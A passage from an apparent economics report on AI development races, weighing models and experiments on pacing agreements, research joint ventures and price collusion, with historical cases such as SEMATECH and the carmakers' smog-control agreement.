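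The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the example, it is a little under six months if the hazard is 3.1 percent a year, almost a year if it is 3.2 percent, and more than five years if it is 4 percent. Above 6 percent, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would rather keep pace with safety even if its rival raced. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, which would be too long at a hazard of 3.1 percent and just short enough at 3.2 percent.

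Firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside a company and provide this information. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of the company's progress, without giving them the findings themselves.

In this version, a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a cheater would face the risk sooner, which would make cheating somewhat less attractive.

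### Where the models disagree

A voluntary agreement could last in the model with the rising threshold if the danger is high enough, but not in Gan's model, where each developer would gain by speeding up again. The main difference is that Gan's developers choose a research share once and never react, so nobody can punish a cheater. Real developers can react, but they may notice cheating late, and a cheater keeps what it has learned. Gan's model is therefore the better guide unless developers can monitor one another closely.

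Whether firms can resume research also matters. In their other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends after a limited advance. Slow detection can keep both racing, because neither wants to stop first. When firms also doubt that their rival would ever stop, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. A pacing agreement that lets developers resume would avoid part of this problem.

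Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually adds danger in a model where teams learn who is close behind them and can respond only by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes pacing easier in a model where firms learn whether a rival has broken its word and can respond in time to discourage cheating. Inspectors who reported only whether developers were keeping to a limit would expose cheating while revealing less about how close the competitors are.

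The models also differ on how rivals respond to one developer's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer's business is worth without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In his main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals do neither, although they slow down somewhat after a drastic cut. Nobody has measured the prize, so there is little basis for expecting rivals to follow a developer that slows down first.

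Faster progress in safety research speeds up the race in Gan's model but makes pacing easier to sustain in the model with the rising threshold. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But developers raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent because each month of delay now prevents less harm, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. In the model with the rising threshold, if safety advances at three quarters of the top speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example fall from 3 and 6 percent to 1.5 and 3 percent, and a hazard of 4 percent no longer leads to a racing equilibrium. Firms that keep pace with safety can now grow faster, so they give up less by not racing.

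This disagreement matters for shared safety work, which would presumably make safety research more productive for every developer. In Gan's calculation, sharing lowers the risk even though developers respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Sharing would help more if developers also agreed to base their pace on the state of safety research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is the most pessimistic, concluding that a shared catastrophe does not restrain the race at all. In its model, each side faces about the same danger whichever of them goes first, so the danger cancels out when a side compares the two, leaving only the fear of a rival with decisive military, political and economic power. Gan's developers and the two firms in the threshold model can each lower the danger by going slower, so for them it doesn't cancel out. A shared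 catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for an agreement most when delay makes AI safer and each developer's pace noticeably affects the total risk. If a developer believes that its rivals will create the same danger on the same date whatever it does, the threat of catastrophe gives it no reason to slow down alone, but it would still have a reason to join an agreement that slowed everyone.

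## Laboratory experiments on research agreements

Economists have tested several of these predictions by paying people, usually students, to act as firms. The experimenter decides how much research leaks, how the firms compete and what agreements they can make, then compares groups that play under different rules. Subjects can't choose their rules, so a difference between groups is good evidence that the rules caused it. Economists can seldom draw that conclusion from data on real companies, because firms that sign research agreements may differ in other ways from firms that don't.

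Decisions in these experiments are much simpler than those at an AI company. Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, paid students between €11.50 and €30.50 for a two-hour session. They had 200 seconds to choose a research budget, and a calculator showed them what any combination of budgets and prices would earn. AI developers make such decisions through large organizations, may wait years for the results, and don't know in advance what their research will produce. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of a rule's effect on behavior than of its size.

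### Non-binding talk and binding contracts

Experimental results fit the basic predictions about leakage and rivals well. In an experiment that Isaac and Reynolds published in 1988, subjects bought draws of numbered balls from a container, and a 10 counted as a successful innovation. *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*, by Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues, reports that subjects drew more balls when innovators kept more of the reward. They also drew more per person in smaller groups, as Loury's model predicts for firms that pay for their research up front.

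Sigrid Suetens tested research agreements directly in an experiment published in 2005. Pairs of subjects chose research budgets for 27 rounds, while production stayed fixed at the Cournot level. Depending on the pair, either none or all of each subject's research leaked to the other. Some pairs could not communicate, some could tell each other how much they intended to invest, and some could sign a binding contract to invest the same amount.

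Without communication, subjects invested more when none of their research leaked than when all of it did, as the theory predicts. Suetens reports in *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets* that communication moved budgets to the joint optimum under full leakage, but that without leakage budgets moved toward the racing equilibrium even when subjects could talk. Binding contracts led to cooperation at both levels of leakage.

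In theory, unenforceable promises should have no effect. Acconcia and colleagues report Suetens's explanation that the messages made subjects see the game as cooperative. That doesn't explain why talk failed without leakage, but the incentives in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model might. A subject gains by returning some of a partner's generosity when leakage is full, and by taking advantage of a partner's restraint when there is none.

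A pacing agreement that limits training runs resembles the case without leakage, in which subjects who could only state their intentions kept racing. Sharing safety work is closer to the case with full leakage, in which talk was enough for subjects to cooperate. The comparison is loose because research in these experiments was not dangerous. If a disaster threatened both players, one player's restraint could make restraint more attractive to the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and talk might then achieve more.

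The contracts also could not be broken, because once a subject accepted a proposal, both partners had to invest the agreed amount. The experiment shows the value of perfect enforcement, but AI developers would have to rely on inspections that might miss violations.

### From research contracts to higher prices

In the 2008 experiment, Suetens let subjects set prices as well as research budgets. She divided 114 students at Tilburg University into 57 pairs, whose members sold similar products to computer-simulated buyers. Every five rounds, each student chose a research budget between 0 and 50, then set a new price in every round. Each unit of research lowered the seller's cost per unit by 1 and, with full leakage, the partner's by the same amount. In 31 of the pairs, the students could propose and sign binding contracts on research. No pair could make an agreement on price or send any other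 message.

The payoffs gave participants a much stronger incentive to collude on price than to cooperate on research. Moving from separate to joint research decisions would raise profits by 3 to 9 percent, while moving from competitive to collusive prices would raise them by 29 to 39 percent.

Suetens measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the price competing sellers would charge, given their research, and 1 is the price a cartel would charge.

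| Rounds | Collusion, no leakage | Collusion, full leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could not sign contracts | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Pairs that could sign but had not | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Pairs that had signed | 0.49 | 0.41 |

For example, suppose nothing leaks and both sellers choose the jointly optimal research budget of 9.5. The competitive price is then 91.2 and the cartel price is about 142.8. A score of 0.21 corresponds to a price of about 102, and a score of 0.49 to about 116.

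The difference between pairs that had signed and pairs that could not sign is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But Suetens decided only which pairs could sign, and those pairs chose whether to do so. More cooperative students may be more willing to sign a research contract and to raise prices, even if the contract has no effect. The low scores of pairs that could have signed but didn't are consistent with this explanation. Suetens suggests instead that these students cut prices to punish partners who had not agreed to a satisfactory contract.

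Two other comparisons suggest that the contracts themselves increased collusion. The 20 pairs of students that signed a contract in only some periods colluded more in those periods, so lasting differences between pairs can't explain the result. Average collusion was also higher among all the pairs that could sign, including those that never did, than among pairs that could not, although Suetens doesn't report a significance test for this comparison.

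The average prices suggest that contracts may not have helped buyers and may have hurt them when research did not leak. With full leakage, average research per seller was 17.4 with contracts available and 10.6 without them. The extra research lowered unit costs by 13.6, and by Suetens's price formula, competing sellers would have lowered their prices by about 10, but the average price was 93.5 in both groups. With no leakage, average research was almost the same in both groups, but the average price was 103.2 with contracts available and 94.3 without them. Prices varied widely between pairs, so these averages are weaker evidence than the collusion scores.

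Students signed more contracts when research leaked fully, and these contracts often set research budgets above the joint optimum. Suetens thinks they may have used generous research offers to signal that they would keep prices high. An offer to cut research would be a less natural signal, because the student making it asks the partner to do less rather than promising to do more. Even so, contracts were associated with higher prices when nothing leaked, the case closest to a pacing agreement.

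Suetens ran another test with 30 students who changed partners every five rounds. They colluded less than students with fixed partners, but again colluded more after signing a contract. A research agreement can therefore affect prices even between sellers who don't expect to deal with each other for long.

Suetens considers her result a minimum, since her subjects were anonymous and real executives who cooperate on research have more opportunities to discuss prices. But the effect may be smaller in the AI market. The experiment had only two sellers, and collusion is usually harder with more. The sellers also competed on price, and *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (Suetens and Potters, 2007) argues from past experiments that subjects who choose prices often collude more than those who choose quantities.

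If cooperation on research developed into full joint control of the market, research could decline too. *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1992) compared markets with one seller and markets with four. The four sellers did more research in total than the single seller and passed on cost reductions to buyers much more quickly.

### Which research agreements subjects choose

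Acconcia and colleagues ran their own experiment with 120 students in Prague. In each round, the students met a new partner and decided whether to cooperate on developing a product. Each had 200 units of money to invest or keep, and investing more raised the chance of success, up to about 50 percent. If only one of the two had the product, that student earned 1,000 units. If both had it, each earned a fraction of that amount, with a larger fraction representing weaker competition. A student who failed might be able to imitate a partner who succeeded.

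Students who cooperated signed a binding contract to invest equal amounts, and both could sell the product if either succeeded. In this report's terms, they formed a joint-venture cartel. The table shows the results for students who received no subsidy, with investment as a share of the 200 units.

| Competition | Chance of imitation | Willing to cooperate | Investment without cooperation | Investment with cooperation |
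|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | 23% | 53% | 42% |
| Strong | High | 35% | 25% | 19% |
| Medium | Low | 34% | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | High | 64% | 30% | 46% |
| Weak | Low | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| Weak | High | 74% | 48% | 64% |

Cooperation reduced research only in the three conditions where most students refused to cooperate. When competition is strong, a student who cooperates gives up the chance of being the only seller, which is a reason to refuse or, after agreeing, to invest less. Sharing a discovery reduces profit only slightly when competition is weak, so students were willing to cooperate and invested more when they did.

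Acconcia and colleagues paid half of the groups a subsidy of 30 units per student for cooperating. With medium competition and a low chance of imitation, the subsidy raised the share of students willing to cooperate from 34 to 72 percent, although those who cooperated still invested less than those who didn't. With weak competition and a high chance of imitation, it had no effect because most students already cooperated.

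These results suggest that AI developers left to themselves would be more likely to form joint ventures that speed up capability research than ones that slow it down, and that a fairly small outside reward could change that. But a pacing agreement would let each developer keep its discoveries, so developers might be more willing to sign one than the students were to share a product. The evidence is also limited because each condition had a single group of ten students, and those who chose to cooperate may have invested differently for reasons other than the cooperation itself.

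### Leaders and followers in patent races

Theory predicts that the leader in a race works harder than the follower and that a large enough lead ends the competition. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which rivals pass through several stages and luck affects their progress. Subjects who were level did invest more as they neared the end. But leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not make leaders behave as if they had no competitor.

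Kassab and Xie (2025) found more support for the theory in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. They paired subjects at random for each race and varied the starting positions and the distance to the goal. Subjects who were level made the greatest effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least. Those who started behind were less likely to win. Subjects also invested more after gaining knowledge from a rival in the previous round, which suggests that leaks can speed up a race.

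The two experiments produced different results on whether leaders try harder than followers who are not far behind. The answer affects how tempting it is to break a pacing agreement. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a cheater's lead is worth a great deal partly because the follower slows down. If followers keep up their effort, as Zizzo's results suggest, a secret lead would be worth less and the agreement would be easier to sustain.

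### When rivals cooperate during a race

Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let the players cooperate during the race. Two subjects invested over several periods until they had enough knowledge for an innovation. In each period they could share the costs in a joint venture, but either could leave and continue alone. If only one subject innovated, that subject earned a monopoly profit. If both innovated separately, chance decided which one won. If they innovated together, they shared the market profits.

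The theory predicts that rivals who start level will cooperate at first. If they expect to compete strongly after the discovery, they will stop cooperating in the last stage, when the saving from sharing costs is small compared with the monopoly profit. If they expect little competition, they will keep cooperating until the discovery. A leader will usually refuse to cooperate with a rival one step behind, and will always refuse if the gap is larger. Silipo also predicts that rivals who cooperate will approach the discovery slowly.

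Silipo reports that the results of 86 races support these predictions, though less clearly than the theory implies. The effect of competition is the best documented. Acconcia and colleagues report that when the prize was larger, which represented weaker competition, subjects were more likely to cooperate throughout the race and make the discovery together.

Developers under an unenforced pacing agreement might behave the same way. Those with similar capabilities could keep to it while a breakthrough seemed distant, then abandon it when one seemed close, which is probably when a slowdown would be most useful. A developer that was well ahead might never join. But Silipo's subjects cooperated partly to share costs, and a pacing agreement would not give developers that benefit. Developers who feared a disaster near the end of the race would, however, have a reason to cooperate that his subjects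 lacked.

### Experiments with risky AI races

Some researchers have begun to test how people behave in races where moving faster is riskier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants recruited online played companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. They could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

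The paper's main finding is that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development. This agrees with one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams know only their own skill and the least skilled take the risks. Under a pacing agreement, the developers furthest behind might therefore be the most tempted to skimp on safety, even if the leaders had more to lose from slowing down.

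A reckless player risked a setback only to its own position. The experiment can therefore help explain why competitors neglect safety, but it does not test whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain them. Testing that would require a game in which one player's unsafe choices could wipe out both players' earnings, and even then the subjects would risk losing only a small payment.

Role-playing games allow more realistic decisions, but researchers have less control over what causes them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game that academics have run since 2019, in which players act as government leaders and company executives. Its developers reported that technology firms in the game generally ended up racing and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. The players in the laboratory race could not deceive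 anyone in this way, because each could see whether the other had chosen safe or unsafe development.

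## Studies of actual research joint ventures

Companies that form research joint ventures have far more at stake than subjects in a laboratory experiment, but they choose whether to cooperate. Studies of real ventures therefore need a good comparison, such as similar firms that stayed out, or a change in the law that made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful.

### Research spending at SEMATECH

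In 1987, 14 leading American chip makers, worried about their shrinking market share, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, to which the US government contributed $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of how the consortium affected its members' research. According to the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH obliged members to spend more on research whose results leak to rivals, which firms acting alone tend to neglect. According to the sharing hypothesis, it let them avoid duplicating each other's research. Members' research spending should rise under the commitment hypothesis and fall under the sharing hypothesis. Only the commitment hypothesis justifies a subsidy, because firms already have a financial reason to avoid duplication.

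Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip makers, using company accounts from 1971 to 1993. Their working paper, *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1994), estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total, or roughly $21 million per member. They concluded that the sharing hypothesis fits better. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant.

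Firms can spend less and make the same progress if they cut only duplicate work. For example, if each of the 14 firms would have paid $10 million for the same test, sharing one test saves $130 million and every firm learns just as much.

But some research that looks like duplication is useful, because many independent trials can make an invention more likely, as Röller and colleagues point out. If each of 14 laboratories has an independent 20 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 percent. With three laboratories, it is about 49 percent. Whether a cut in spending slows progress therefore depends on whether the laboratories would have tried different approaches.

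Free riding could also explain the lower spending. In the models where members of a joint venture pool their results but choose their effort separately, they do less research and progress slows. To tell the explanations apart, economists would need to know what the members discovered as well as what they spent.

The comparison has other weaknesses. SEMATECH's members were the industry's leading firms, so the firms outside it were not a close match for them. Members that were losing market share might have changed their research budgets anyway. The data cover only about six years after the consortium began, and one consortium is weak evidence for a general rule.

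Studies of other American ventures found more favorable effects on research spending. Röller and colleagues found that firms spent more on research in ventures with many participants and in ventures whose members were similar in size. In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2010), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts found that firms raised their research spending after joining ventures with companies that were not their competitors. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, included direct rivals.

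### Patents from Japanese research consortia

SEMATECH was partly a response to research cooperation among Japanese companies. A 1961 Japanese law provided for industrial research associations, and the trade ministry, MITI, encouraged companies to form joint ventures. By the early 1980s, many American scholars, officials and executives thought this cooperation gave Japanese companies an advantage.

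Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied many government-sponsored Japanese consortia in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2000), measuring results mainly by the participating firms' patents. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when the work was closer to basic research, and somewhat worse when members competed more directly in the product market.

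These results agree with the theory that firms gain most from joint research when findings leak easily and competition is weak. But patent counts are an imperfect measure of progress, since one patent may be worth far more than another. The government may also have sponsored consortia in fields that were already promising, in which case firms would have produced some of the patents anyway.

### How joint research can raise or lower prices

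The experiments on price collusion suggested that agreements on research can lead to higher prices. Economists have proposed several explanations, and in two of them the effect depends on what the firms can observe and enforce.

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Stephen Martin's *R&D Joint Ventures and Tacit Product Market Collusion* (1995) argues that a joint venture can help sustain this collusion because firms can also retaliate by ending the research agreement.

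Suppose the two firms in the price cartel example care much less about later profits, perhaps because they expect the market to change, and value each year's profit at half of the previous year's. A firm that breaks the cartel gains about $56 in the first year and loses $50 in every later year. Those later losses are worth only $50 today, so the firm cheats. If the firms also have a joint venture worth $10 a year to each of them, and cheating would end it, the later losses are worth $60 today and the firm keeps to the cartel price. The venture therefore raises prices even if its members never discuss prices in it.

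Martin assumes that firms can write enforceable contracts about research, but Cabral (2000), in *R&D cooperation and product market competition*, assumes that they cannot, because neither firm sees how hard the other is working. Both firms benefit equally from any discovery, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. Cabral found that firms may choose to charge less than the monopoly price until they make the discovery, because lower profits today give each firm a stronger reason to work toward higher profits later.

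For example, suppose that research costs each firm $10 million a year. The chance of a discovery within a year is 50 percent if both firms do research and 10 percent if only one does. At the monopoly price, each firm earns $20 million a year from sales before the discovery and $24 million after it. If the firms value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, they both gain by doing research together. But a firm that secretly stops for a year saves $10 million and loses about $9.2 million on average, because the discovery is more likely to be delayed. If both firms lower their prices before the discovery so that each earns $18.5 million a year from sales, the average loss from stopping rises to about $10.1 million, and neither firm stops.

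Buyers benefit from the lower price until the firms make the discovery and return to the monopoly price. If the firms could enforce their research promises in court, they would do the same research without lowering their prices. A policy that helps firms write binding research contracts can therefore hurt buyers in this model. The firms could also motivate each other by agreeing to abandon the project with some probability if it has not yet succeeded. Cabral notes that many real research agreements end within a year, although they may end for other reasons.

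### Slower research to protect high prices

In another version of Cabral's model, research is free, but firms still hold back on it because a discovery would make price collusion harder to sustain. In his example, the discovery is a new product so popular that both firms sell everything they can make. A price war would then do them little harm, so the threat of one would no longer deter either firm from cutting its price. If the firms expect the discovery soon, each has a reason to undercut the other now, because it will probably escape punishment.

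Suppose that with the old product each firm earns $50 million a year if both collude and nothing in a price war. With the new product each earns $60 million either way. The firms again value a dollar next year at 90 cents. If full research effort is certain to produce the discovery this year, each firm can gain nearly $50 million by undercutting the other, so collusion breaks down.

Now suppose the firms hold back just enough to leave a 10 percent chance that the discovery isn't made in a given year. If it isn't made after one firm has cheated, the firms stop their research and fight a lasting price war. A firm that cheats can therefore expect to lose about $53 million, which is enough to deter it. Each firm's expected profits, in today's money, rise from $540 million to about $589 million. Buyers pay more and may wait longer for the better product.

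The firms in Cabral's model would save nothing by slowing down, and their only reason to do so is to keep prices high, whereas firms in an ordinary research cartel slow down to save money on research. Cabral derived the result from strong assumptions, including that either firm can stop progress by doing no research.

### Joining a venture when collusion becomes riskier

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky 2022) uses a change in antitrust policy to test whether American firms joined research joint ventures partly to collude. Under the US Department of Justice's leniency policy, the first member of a price cartel to report it can avoid criminal charges. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for a firm that reported before any investigation had begun, made it available after an investigation had started, and protected the firm's employees. The following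 year it extended leniency to individuals who reported collusion on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

The new rules made collusion riskier, because any member might report the others, but did not make joint research less useful. If firms joined ventures only to do research, the change should therefore not have affected whether they joined.

Sovinsky combined company accounts with records of ventures registered between 1986 and 2001 under the 1984 American law on joint research. She estimated the chance that a firm would join each venture available to it in a given year, taking account of the firm's size, finances and research. The estimates depend on how she defined each market.

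| Industry | Chance of joining a given venture in a year | Average fall after the change | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | About 1 percent | 41 percent | 21 to 90 percent |
| Telecommunications | About 2 to 6 percent | 34 percent | 20 to 94 percent |
| Petroleum refining | About 10 to 12 percent | 33 percent | 24 to 54 percent |

These are relative changes from low starting points. In the broadest computer market, the chance of joining a given venture fell by about 0.3 percentage points from a base of 1.1 percent. The estimates also do not show that 41 percent of computer ventures were secret cartels, because some firms may have wanted both the research and the chance to collude, and stayed out only when collusion became too risky.

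Before the change, computer firms were more likely to join a venture when its members had a large combined market share, which would make a price cartel more profitable. Afterward, the members' market share made little difference. This pattern supports Sovinsky's explanation because a general decline in joint research would not obviously have affected ventures with large market shares more than others. However, long-distance telephone companies still preferred ventures with large market shares after the change.

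The main weakness of Sovinsky's study is that the leniency policy applied to every firm, so she had no similar, unaffected firms for comparison. Telecommunications regulation and the computer market were also changing in the mid-1990s, and she warns that her estimates may reflect some of these changes. She found no significant effect of the policy on research spending or patents, which makes a general fall in the value of research a less likely explanation.

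The timing is also open to question. Telecommunications firms joined fewer ventures after the 1993 revision, but computer and petroleum firms did so only after the extension to individuals. Sovinsky used the 1993 date for telecommunications and based her main conclusions about computers and petroleum on the later date. Choosing the date separately for each industry makes it easier to find an effect. When she tried false dates in the surrounding years, she found almost no negative effects, which is reassuring, but less so than if she had fixed a single date in advance.

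Sovinsky also chose industries with a history of antitrust cases. When she pooled firms from all industries, her main estimates of the fall in joining were only 1.5 to 4 percent, and 2 to 5.5 percent for ventures between rivals. The petroleum results are the least certain of the three, partly because her data omit the large foreign producers.

Joint research and price fixing can occur in the same industry, as a case involving memory chips shows. The Department of Justice charged Samsung, Infineon, Hynix and Elpida with fixing the price of a common type of computer memory. All four pleaded guilty and were fined a total of more than $732 million. Micron, a member of SEMATECH that also took part in the conspiracy, sought leniency and paid no criminal fine. Sovinsky notes that these companies had taken part in various research ventures. This does not prove that the ventures led to the cartel,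 since chip makers also had other opportunities to meet.

### Market shares after joining a venture

Duso and colleagues tested for collusion by measuring how firms' market shares changed after they joined a venture. If joint research makes members more efficient, they can take customers from firms outside the venture. If members collude, they raise prices and lose some customers to outsiders. A rise in members' market share therefore suggests that efficiency gains outweighed the effects of collusion, and a fall suggests the reverse.

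The study compared members of American ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 with other firms in the same industries, using about 36,600 yearly observations. It adjusted for each firm's earlier market share and research spending. Because successful innovators may be more likely to join, it also used firms' past patents and size to predict which would join. The table shows the estimated effects over three years.

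| Type of cooperation | Change in a member's market share | Statistical significance reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any joint venture | +0.2 percentage points | Not significant |
| Ventures without competitors | +3.4 points | Significant at 5 percent |
| Ventures with competitors | −0.2 points | Not significant |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 points | Not significant |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 points | Significant at 10 percent |
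| Large network of competitors | −2.8 points | Significant at 5 percent |

Ventures between firms that did not compete seem to have made their members more efficient. For ventures between competitors, the average effect was close to zero. Duso and colleagues interpret this as the effects of collusion and more efficient production offsetting each other, but the average would also be close to zero if the ventures had little effect on either collusion or efficiency.

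The network results are based on all the competitors that a firm meets through its ventures. In 1999, the oil company Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors through several ventures, but no more than five in any one venture. Firms in large networks had an average market share of 16 percent, so a loss of 2.8 points is substantial. Duso and colleagues estimate that a network is likely to lead to collusion once it includes more than 18 percent of a firm's competitors. Of the 678 firms that had joined a venture with a competitor, 198 were above that level at some point.

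Free riding might also reduce members' market share. If members do less research after joining, outsiders may overtake them even without price fixing. Duso and colleagues tested this by looking at networks of firms that do not compete with each other. Members of medium and large networks gained market share, which suggests that size alone does not make joint research inefficient. But the test does not fully rule out free riding among competitors, because they are also reluctant to help each other win customers.

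The study has no data on prices, so its evidence of collusion is indirect. It also excludes foreign sales and assigns all of each firm's business to one industry, which is a crude way to measure a large company's market share.

Klaus Gugler and Ralph Siebert found a more favorable result for the American semiconductor industry in *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures* (2007). According to Duso and colleagues, they found that joint ventures raised members' market share by 0.52 percentage points, about the same effect as mergers. By the reasoning above, the ventures' efficiency gains outweighed any collusion. A venture that can do this as well as a merger has the advantage of leaving the companies independent.

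The two studies are compatible. Gugler and Siebert estimated an average across joint ventures in one industry, and Duso and colleagues also found a small positive average. An average can be positive even if the largest networks collude, as long as other ventures make their members more efficient. Gugler and Siebert's result therefore does not show that a venture of all the leading firms would be harmless.

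### Lessons for AI developers

The firms in these studies formed their ventures to advance research, so the estimates do not indicate how much a pacing agreement would slow AI development. The estimates are more relevant to sharing safety work, and to the risk that either kind of cooperation could weaken price competition.

Developers who spend less on safety after they start sharing results may be just as safe as before if they have only stopped building the same testing software twice. Cuts to the testing itself would be more worrying. Suppose two developers test the same AI model, each finds 60 percent of its dangerous flaws, and their successes are independent. Together they find 84 percent. Replacing the two tests with one would save money but find fewer flaws. Developers could avoid this loss by sharing tools and results while keeping some of their testing separate.

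The Japanese evidence also supports cooperation on basic safety research, such as interpretability, because developers can learn from one another and its findings are further from a finished product. It offers less support for joint work on safety features that developers use to attract customers.

The 18 percent threshold is hard to apply to AI because the typical industry in Duso and colleagues' data had 34 firms. If three of five leading developers cooperated, each would be connected to half of its competitors. A pacing agreement would probably have to include all five to be effective. The exact threshold may not hold in such a small market, but the finding that wide networks of competitors are riskier is a reason to watch prices.

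Martin's explanation applies differently to sharing safety findings and to a pacing agreement. If a developer cut its prices, the others could threaten to stop sharing safety findings with it. But carrying out that threat could make its AI systems more dangerous to everyone, including the developers that stopped sharing, so the threat would be less credible than one to withhold ordinary product research. Under a pacing agreement, developers could threaten to resume racing. The more they valued the agreement, the more they would lose if it ended, so the threat could support higher prices if they believed it. It would be less believable if racing were so dangerous that a developer would prefer to keep to the slower pace whatever its rivals did.

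A pacing agreement would lack a joint venture's cost savings to offset any higher prices, so customers would have to weigh those prices against the gain in safety. Cabral's model also raises the possibility that developers would slow down to keep prices high. They might do so if they were already colluding and expected their next AI models to attract more customers than their computing power could serve, because the threat of a price war would then be weaker. Outsiders could find it hard to tell this motive from caution, because both would lead developers to delay the same models.

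## Cases in which rivals agreed to hold technology back

The companies in those ventures set out to advance research. In four well-documented cases, rivals agreed to hold technology back or were accused of doing so. These cases are the closest precedents for a pacing agreement, with the important difference that the public mostly stood to gain from the technology. Two of them grew out of joint research on cleaner cars.

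### The American carmakers and smog

Los Angeles began to have smog in the 1940s, and in the early 1950s the biochemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of it to car exhaust. In 1953 the American carmakers agreed to research the problem together. Two years later they signed an agreement to exchange technical data and license their pollution-control patents to one another, which made the program a research joint venture.

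The agreement also contained a restriction that was not necessary for sharing research. No company could release information about a pollution-control device, or announce that it would use one, unless the others agreed, as Judge Manuel Real of the US District Court for the Central District of California explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). A company that made a discovery therefore could not use it to win customers before its rivals were ready.

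A committee of the carmakers' trade association ran the exchange, so each member could follow what the others were doing. Members could also easily notice public announcements. In 1957 Ford boasted to the press about an early device for cleaning exhaust, and the other companies rebuked it, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a critical history by Jack Doyle.

The best-known delay concerned a simple system that feeds gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the cylinders to burn. Engineers had understood the principle since the 1920s, and the crankcase produced about a quarter of a car's pollution. States and cities that later sued the carmakers claimed that the companies could have installed the system in their 1960 models. The companies installed it in 1961 models in California and in 1963 models in the rest of the country.

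Companies outside the agreement ended another delay. California law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had certified two suitable devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from companies that did not make cars, and two months later the carmakers said they would meet the deadline for 1966 models. They did so with engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957. Most of the outside companies then stopped or shelved their work, so the firms that forced the change earned little from it. TIME's *Autos* reported that the US government also accused the carmakers of jointly limiting what they would pay outsiders for patents. Such a limit would have further reduced the reward for inventing a better device.

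The California law helps explain why a carmaker might not welcome its own discovery. A working device could lead the state to require controls on every new car, while much of the benefit would go to people who breathed the air rather than to the customer who paid for the device. Even without the agreement, carmakers would have had little reason to hurry, and free riding may have slowed them further, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the agreement caused.

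The Justice Department's investigation included an 18-month grand jury, which ended without an indictment. A 1968 internal memo, which a congressman published in 1971, had recommended a criminal case. The department instead filed a civil suit in January 1969, charging the companies with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled that October without paying a fine. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the US District Court for the Central District of California noted that they would not accept any settlement in which they admitted liability. Their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, told the court he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem.

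No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. In 1973 Judge Real dismissed 34 follow-on suits by states, cities and others. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices, but ruled that antitrust law gave him no power to make the companies clean up the air. By then the plaintiffs had stopped trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices.

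Their lawyers did say that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy", which would suggest that the agreement had mattered. According to Pop History Dig, however, the companies went on resisting pollution rules for decades without needing to conspire. The Clean Air Act of 1970 also changed the companies' incentives soon after the settlement, so comparing the years before and after the settlement cannot establish whether the agreement mattered.

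According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls, which also ruled out some useful cooperation. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced it for a final five years and set more precise limits. The companies could do joint research, but they could not agree to delay installing a device or to withhold separate statements from regulators. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

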